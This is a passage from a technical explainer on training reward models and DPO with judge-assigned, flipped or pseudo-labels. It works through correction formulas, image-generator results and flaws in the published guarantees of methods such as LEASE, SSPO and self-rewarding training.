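Suppose a reward model's average loss on the judge's labels is 0.50. On the human-labelled pairs, its loss averages 0.06 higher with the human labels than with the judge's. The corrected loss is 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56.

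The correction matters because it differs between reward models. Suppose a second model has learned the judge's bias toward long answers. Its loss on the judge's labels is only 0.40, but the correction from the human-labelled pairs adds 0.20, for a total of 0.60. The correction therefore makes training favour the first model instead of the second.

If people label a random sample of the pairs, the corrected loss for any fixed model equals, on average, the loss that human labels on every pair would give, however bad the judge is. But if they label only the pairs on which reward models disagree, as in SURF, the correction estimates the judge's error from hard pairs and applies that estimate to all the others.

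The labeller also has to be independent of the human labels. If a reward model has fitted those labels perfectly, its own labels on the same pairs match them, so the difference is zero and nothing gets corrected. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend a pretrained judge over self-training. Splitting the human labels into two halves, one for the labeller and one for the correction, would work in theory, but both the labeller and the correction would be worse when labels are scarce.

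### DeDPO on image generators

Pham and colleagues used the correction to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, which turn text into images. They built on DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Because the loss depends on the label in a straight line, the correction amounts to replacing the label on each human-labelled pair with

$$y+\frac{N}{n}\,(z-y)$$

With 1,250 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000, N/n is 4. If the judge labels a pair 1 and the person agrees, the target is 1. If the person labels it 0 instead, the target is 1 − 4 = −3. This target is below the person's label of 0 to make up for the judge's similar mistakes on pairs that nobody checked.

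An ordinary label of 0 pushes the model less as the model comes to agree with it, but a target of −3 always pushes with a strength of at least 3. The loss on that pair therefore has no minimum, much like the loss with STRAPPER's peer term, so something else has to stop training. The target also amplifies the person's mistakes as much as their correct labels.

The table shows the average PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image. FiFA and HPDv2 are the two sets of training pairs. Every row uses 1,250 human labels except the second, which uses 5,000. The last three rows add 3,750 pairs labelled by a judge model.

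| Training labels | FiFA, SD 1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| All the human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| Qwen's labels added, no correction | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| Qwen's labels added, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| CLIP's labels added, corrected | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |

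With Qwen as the judge, the corrected method matched or slightly beat training on all the human labels in every column. The second column is the most informative because it shows the largest gap between training on a few human labels and training on all of them. Qwen's labels closed almost all of that gap with the correction, but little of it without.

The first column is harder to explain, because with the correction CLIP's labels did nearly as well as Qwen's, even though they are about as good as coin flips. The gain can't come from information about what people prefer, but it may come from the amplified targets or from having more images to train on. If every method ran for the same 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, training on the human labels alone repeated each pair about 100 times, compared with about 26 times for the larger set. In the other three columns, CLIP's labels brought no gain,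 as expected.

Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare images for 200 prompts. It preferred images from the corrected SDXL model in about 57% of cases and images from the model trained on all the human labels in roughly 30%, although the two models had almost equal PickScores. The evaluation used no human raters, and Gemini may share some of Qwen's preferences.

### When few labels make the correction noisy

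The correction is an average over the human-labelled pairs, so it becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Suppose the difference between the loss under the human label and the loss under the judge's label has a standard deviation of 0.60 across pairs. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.60/√1,250, or about 0.017, so an estimated correction of 0.06 is fairly reliable. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.06, as large as the correction itself, and with 25 it is 0.12. Adding more judge-labelled pairs doesn't reduce this error.

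The judge's accuracy matters too. At the start of training, the model gives every pair a probability of about 0.5, so all labels push equally hard. A rough calculation then compares the variance of the corrected push with that of the human labels alone. If the judge agrees with people on a share a of pairs, and there are very many unlabelled pairs, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{variance with correction}}{\text{variance with human labels only}}\approx 4\,(1-a)$$

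For a judge with 80% agreement, the ratio is 0.8, equivalent to having about 25% more human labels. At 75% agreement the ratio is 1, so the judge doesn't help, and at 68%, the level of the chatbot judges, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Using a judge that labels at random is equivalent to losing half the human labels. Giving the judge's labels less weight in both parts of the formula would limit the harm and still keep the loss correct on average.

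By this estimate, Qwen's labels shouldn't have been able to replace three quarters of the human ones, so some of the gain in the table probably came from something else. Another experiment by Pham and colleagues supports this. They replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of them at random, which gives about the same error rate as Qwen's. With these labels, the corrected method scored 21.72 on FiFA with Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly below the 21.76 from a quarter of the human labels alone.

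They also kept the human labels at about 1,250 and raised the number of judge-labelled pairs from 3,800 to 98,800. The corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, while the uncorrected one peaked at 21.82 and fell to 21.69. The correction prevented the decline, but the extra pairs barely improved the corrected score. None of the experiments used fewer than about 1,250 human labels, so it is unknown from these results whether the method would work with the 10 or 100 that many of the robot experiments had.

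## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Pham and colleagues could correct for their judge's errors because people had labelled some of the same pairs. Methods without such human labels often rely on theorems, which hold only if the errors fit their assumptions. The simplest assumption is that wrong labels are random and equally likely on every pair.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose a teacher prefers segment A with probability P, and chance then reverses the label with probability ε, the *flip rate*. The recorded label favours A if the teacher preferred A and nothing flipped, or preferred B and the label flipped:

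$$P_{\text{observed}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P$$

With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the ranking survives:

$$P_{\text{observed}}-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\,(P-\tfrac12)$$

If ε is below one half, the observed probability is above one half exactly when P is, so flips shrink the majority for the better segment but don't reverse it.

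Flipped labels do distort the rewards. At a 20% flip rate, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, which under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks the reward gap from 2.2 to 1.0. Large gaps shrink most, because no observed gap can exceed 1.4 at that flip rate. This can reverse the ranking of segments that nobody compared directly. Suppose A's true total reward is 4.0 above C's, B's is 1.5 above D's, and D's is 1.5 above C's, so A is better than B by 1.0. A model that fits the flipped labels on those three pairs perfectly puts A 1.3 above C, B 0.8 above D, and D 0.8 above C. B is then 1.6 above C, so the model ranks B above A, however many labels it gets on those pairs.

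Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this distortion by changing the loss. With ℓ for the ordinary loss, y for the recorded label and ȳ for its opposite, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

"Provably Robust DPO" corrects the training loss for randomly flipped preference labels so that, averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on the clean label. The paper develops this correction for DPO but notes that it also works for reward models. For a simple class of policies, it proves that a flip rate of ε increases the estimation error by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2ε), and that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At a 20% flip rate the factor is 1.7, which takes 2.8 times as many pairs to offset. At 40% it is 5, which takes 25 times as many.

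The proof assumes a known flip rate, and even then the correction removes only the average distortion. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped a share of the labels in a language-model dataset and gave the correction the exact rate. A judge model compared the resulting model with one trained by DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. The corrected model's win rate was 49.4% with 10% of labels flipped and 40.0% with 30% flipped. Without the correction, the figures were 45.9% and 34.5%.

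A teacher may also err more in one direction, for example by favouring whichever segment comes first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that this case reduces to the simpler one with a single error rate, because randomly swapping the order of the segments averages the two rates. If the rates are 30% and 10%, and the better segment comes first half the time, the single rate is 20%.

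### Why pseudo-label errors are different

The formula for flipped labels still holds if ε differs from pair to pair, but the majority preference reverses for pairs where ε exceeds one half. Pseudo-labels are an extreme case because a fixed reward model gives a pair the same label every time, whether right or wrong. An overall error rate of 10% could come from a model that mislabels every pair with a collision and gets everything else right. Collecting more pseudo-labels from that model repeats these errors instead of averaging them out.

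The errors also change as the model trains. Xu and colleagues' PerSPL replaces all the pseudo-labels after each round, so a flip rate measured in one round may be wrong in the next. The pseudo-labels all depend on the same few human comparisons, so they aren't independent observations.

Luo and colleagues' simulations show that the pattern of errors matters. They measured the angle between the learned and the true direction of preference, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Ordinary DPO had an angle error of 0.38 when the flips were random and 0.59 when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for the flip rate reduced the overall error in both cases by improving the size of the learned preferences, but it left the angle unchanged.

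Luo and colleagues' own method gives each pair a reliability weight, which can fall far enough to reverse the label. They prove that the method recovers the right direction even if a fixed share of labels is wrong and the errors depend on the features. However, the proof assumes that the initial fit points in nearly the right direction. The initial fit can meet this condition if labels are flipped at random and the data are symmetric, but errors that follow a pattern can prevent it. In the simulation with patterned errors, the method lowered the angle error only from 0.59 to 0.57. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't cover the settings they used for the language model.

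They also derive a limit on how well any filter can find wrong labels. Suppose a filter has the true reward, sees one label on a pair, and must decide whether someone reversed it. If reversal is as likely as not, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|R_A-R_B|}}$$

People following the Bradley–Terry model would pick the worse segment 12% of the time when the reward gap is 2.0. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 pairs requires gaps of about 9. The problem is harder for RIME and similar filters because they have only a learned reward to work with.

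### LEASE's bound on the reward model

Liu and colleagues give a theorem for LEASE that includes the pseudo-label error. It limits the reward model's expected loss, meaning its average loss on new, correctly labelled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+\eta\,\Omega+4\,\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

- The training loss covers both human labels and pseudo-labels.
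- η is the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and Ω is the largest loss a pair can have.
- 𝔎, written as a Gothic R in the formula, is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the available reward models can fit purely random signs. It is large for a class of models flexible enough to memorise noise.
- The last term covers bad luck in the sample and shrinks as the numbers of labelled pairs, N_l, and unlabelled pairs, N_u, grow.

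At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 100 labelled pairs, the last term is 0.41. Adding 10,000 pseudo-labelled pairs cuts it to 0.04. But suppose 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the model gives each wrong label a probability of 0.99. The true label then has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6, so ηΩ can reach 0.46. The sum of the two terms can therefore rise from 0.41 to 0.50. With these numbers, pseudo-labels lower the sum only if fewer than 8% are wrong.

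The last term is also too small as printed. The textbook inequality behind it applies to losses between 0 and 1, a condition Liu and colleagues leave out. If losses can reach 4.6, the term grows by the same factor, to 1.88 with 100 pairs and 0.19 with 10,100. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, so a bound of 1.88 is worthless. Pseudo-labels now appear to help because they reduce that figure to 0.65 (0.19 + 0.46), but this is nearly worthless too, even before adding the training loss and the complexity.

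Ω must cover the loss on both the pseudo-label and the true label. Liu and colleagues argue that accepting only confident labels keeps Ω from becoming too large. High confidence does keep the loss on the pseudo-label small (0.01 at a confidence of 0.99), but when the pseudo-label is wrong, the loss on the true label rises with confidence. The table shows the resulting error term for pairs exactly at each confidence level.

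| Confidence | Loss on the true label, if the pseudo-label is wrong | Error term if 10% are wrong | Error term if the model is calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

A stricter threshold can still reduce the error term, but only if the share of wrong labels falls faster than the loss on each one grows. This holds for a calibrated model, but apparently not for LEASE's models on the robot-hand tasks, where 12.6% of labels were wrong at a threshold of 0.95. The error term there would be at least 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated model.

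Strictly, Ω has to cover every reward model in the class, not just the trained one. SURF limits the reward per step to between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 50-step segments can differ by 100, and the loss from ranking them wrongly can reach 100. With 10% wrong labels, the error term in the guarantee would then be 10.

### What filtering does to the bound

The appendix to the LEASE paper omits the filter from the proof on the grounds that it doesn't affect the result, but this is true only of the error term, which just counts wrong labels in a given set. The other terms rely on the assumption that the training pairs are independent draws from the same distribution as the new pairs, and a filter that accepts only confident predictions breaks that assumption.

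Suppose the filter accepts 40% of pairs, and the reward model's average loss is 0.10 on the kind of pairs the filter accepts and 0.80 on the rest. The model's overall loss is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.52. A guarantee based on accepted pairs could correctly bound the loss at a little over 0.10 for that 40%, but it wouldn't cover the other 60%, which includes most of the close comparisons.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of example. If the filter accepted one in ten close pairs, each accepted pair could count ten times. A hard threshold accepts none of them, so there is nothing to reweight. The last term of the bound should also count only accepted pairs. At 40% coverage, 10,000 unlabelled pairs add only 4,000 to the sample, which raises the term as printed from 0.04 to 0.06.

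LEASE has the same difficulty even before filtering, because its unlabelled segments come from running the current policy in a learned simulator, while its human-labelled segments come from logged data. A small test set of human comparisons would be more informative than the theorem. If a reward model correctly ranks 80 of 100 randomly chosen held-out pairs, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and this estimate requires no assumptions about pseudo-labels.

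### From the reward model to the policy

A low average loss doesn't ensure a good policy, as Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm showed. LEASE's second theorem is meant to connect the two. It limits how much worse the learned policy, π̂, can be than μ, the policy that produced the log:

$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi)\le\xi+\frac{1+C}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4K}{NL^2}\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\frac{4R_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)}{NL}}\right)$$

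J is the true return, γ discounts later rewards, and ξ is the loss due to the offline learning algorithm. N is the number of preference pairs, L is the segment length and R_max is the largest reward per step. K is a constant, and 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward models. The coefficient C describes how reward errors carry over from the log to the learned policy.

The pseudo-label error rate, η, doesn't appear in this bound. The proof covers a reward model trained on the original preference data, so it gives no guarantee for the new part of LEASE, which is training on generated pairs. Liu and colleagues argue that generated pairs can tighten the result. But if pseudo-labels counted toward N, adding 10,000 of them to 100 original pairs would make the second square root about ten times smaller, even if every added label were wrong. With rewards up to 1 and 50-step segments, it would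 fall from 0.049 to 0.005.

The coefficient causes another problem. It is a ratio of average reward errors:

$$C=\left|\frac{\text{average error on steps the learned policy visits}}{\text{average error on steps in the log}}\right|$$

Positive and negative errors cancel in these averages. Suppose the reward model overrates half the logged steps by 1.0 and underrates the other half by 0.9. The average error on the log is 0.05. For a policy that takes only overrated steps, the average error is 1.0, so C is 20. If the underrating were 0.99 instead, the average error on the log would fall to 0.005 and C would rise to 200, but the policy's average error would still be 1.0.

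Liu and colleagues say that C shrinks as the reward model improves and as the learned policy approaches the logged one. The claim about the policies is right in the limit, since C is 1 when the two are the same. The claim about the reward model doesn't follow, because a better reward model can reduce the ratio's denominator faster than its numerator. The earlier coefficient they compare C with squares the errors in its denominator, so the errors can't cancel.

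The proof also makes a more basic mistake in bounding the average reward error from comparisons alone. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every step raises both totals in a pair of 50-step segments by 25 and leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can't show whether a reward model is 0.5 too high everywhere. The proof adds the errors on the two segments, but the Bradley–Terry model depends on the difference between them. It also treats p(1 − p) as at least one quarter, when one quarter is its largest possible value and it falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

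The policy bound doesn't hold as printed. A theorem about differences between rewards might repair it, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that runs for a fixed time.

### SSPO's separating threshold

Lee and colleagues back SSPO's labelling threshold with a theorem. Let the rewards of winning and losing responses have means μ_w and μ_l, with μ_w the higher, and let both distributions have tails no heavier than those of normal distributions with spreads σ_w and σ_l. Choose distances t₁ and t₂ so that

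$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha$$

where n is the number of labelled pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂ lies above every losing response and below every winning one.

The equation for the threshold can hold only if the gap between the means is t₁ + t₂, and a higher mean for winning responses doesn't ensure that. With 611 pairs, equal spreads and α = 0.05, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5σ, so the means must be about 9σ apart. If rewards follow normal distributions and a threshold sorts 90% of responses correctly, the means are only about 2.6σ apart.

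More labelled data makes the condition stricter, because the threshold has to separate every response. With 6,113 pairs, the required gap is about 10σ. Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for a model that has already learned a sufficient margin. In their plots, the two groups overlap heavily early in training and separate later.

Even if the model perfectly separated the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled data, this would not guarantee that it could separate other responses. SSPO assigns pseudo-labels to answers from another dataset, where the prompts differ and rewards may not be comparable. The model can also separate the 611 labelled pairs by memorising them, without learning anything that applies to new answers.

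Lee and colleagues argue that the training updates from nearly random pseudo-labels would partly cancel out. This argument again assumes that labels flip at random. Applying a threshold, however, repeats the reward model's biases, so the updates reinforce one another.

### Theorems about repeated self-training

The 2021 theorem by Wei, Shen and colleagues shows that self-training can correct its own mistakes, but it requires the separation assumption, which fails in Kang and colleagues' driving example. A newer theorem by Aouad and colleagues predicts that noisy preferences produce the same trend as clean labels once there are enough comparisons. The errors in their test don't depend on the model being trained, so the test provides little evidence about a model that labels its own pairs.

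*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model trained only on its own responses and scores. In each round, the model writes two responses to a prompt and scores each by the log-probability it assigns to that response. A DPO-style update then makes higher-scoring responses more likely, and the updated model supplies the scores for the next round.

Their results depend on a *condition number*, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response:

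$$\kappa=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response always has a probability of 0.25, κ is 4. κ can be much larger for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9, κ is at least about 38,000. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one round of training on n examples fails on a share of prompts at least proportional to √(κ/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. Over several rounds, the influence of the starting model decreases exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

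In this guarantee, "failure" means that the model assigns its most probable response a probability of one half or less. The definition doesn't involve human preferences, so the guarantee falls short of what pseudo-labelling needs. The analysis also assumes that the most probable response keeps a minimum probability and a minimum lead over the second most probable one in every round.

A small example shows what the theorem guarantees. With the update's strength set to 1 and unlimited data, each round of self-training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. The model becomes more consistent with each round, but the ranking of the responses never changes. If people prefer the second response, two rounds have cut the probability of the preferred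 response from 30% to 11%.
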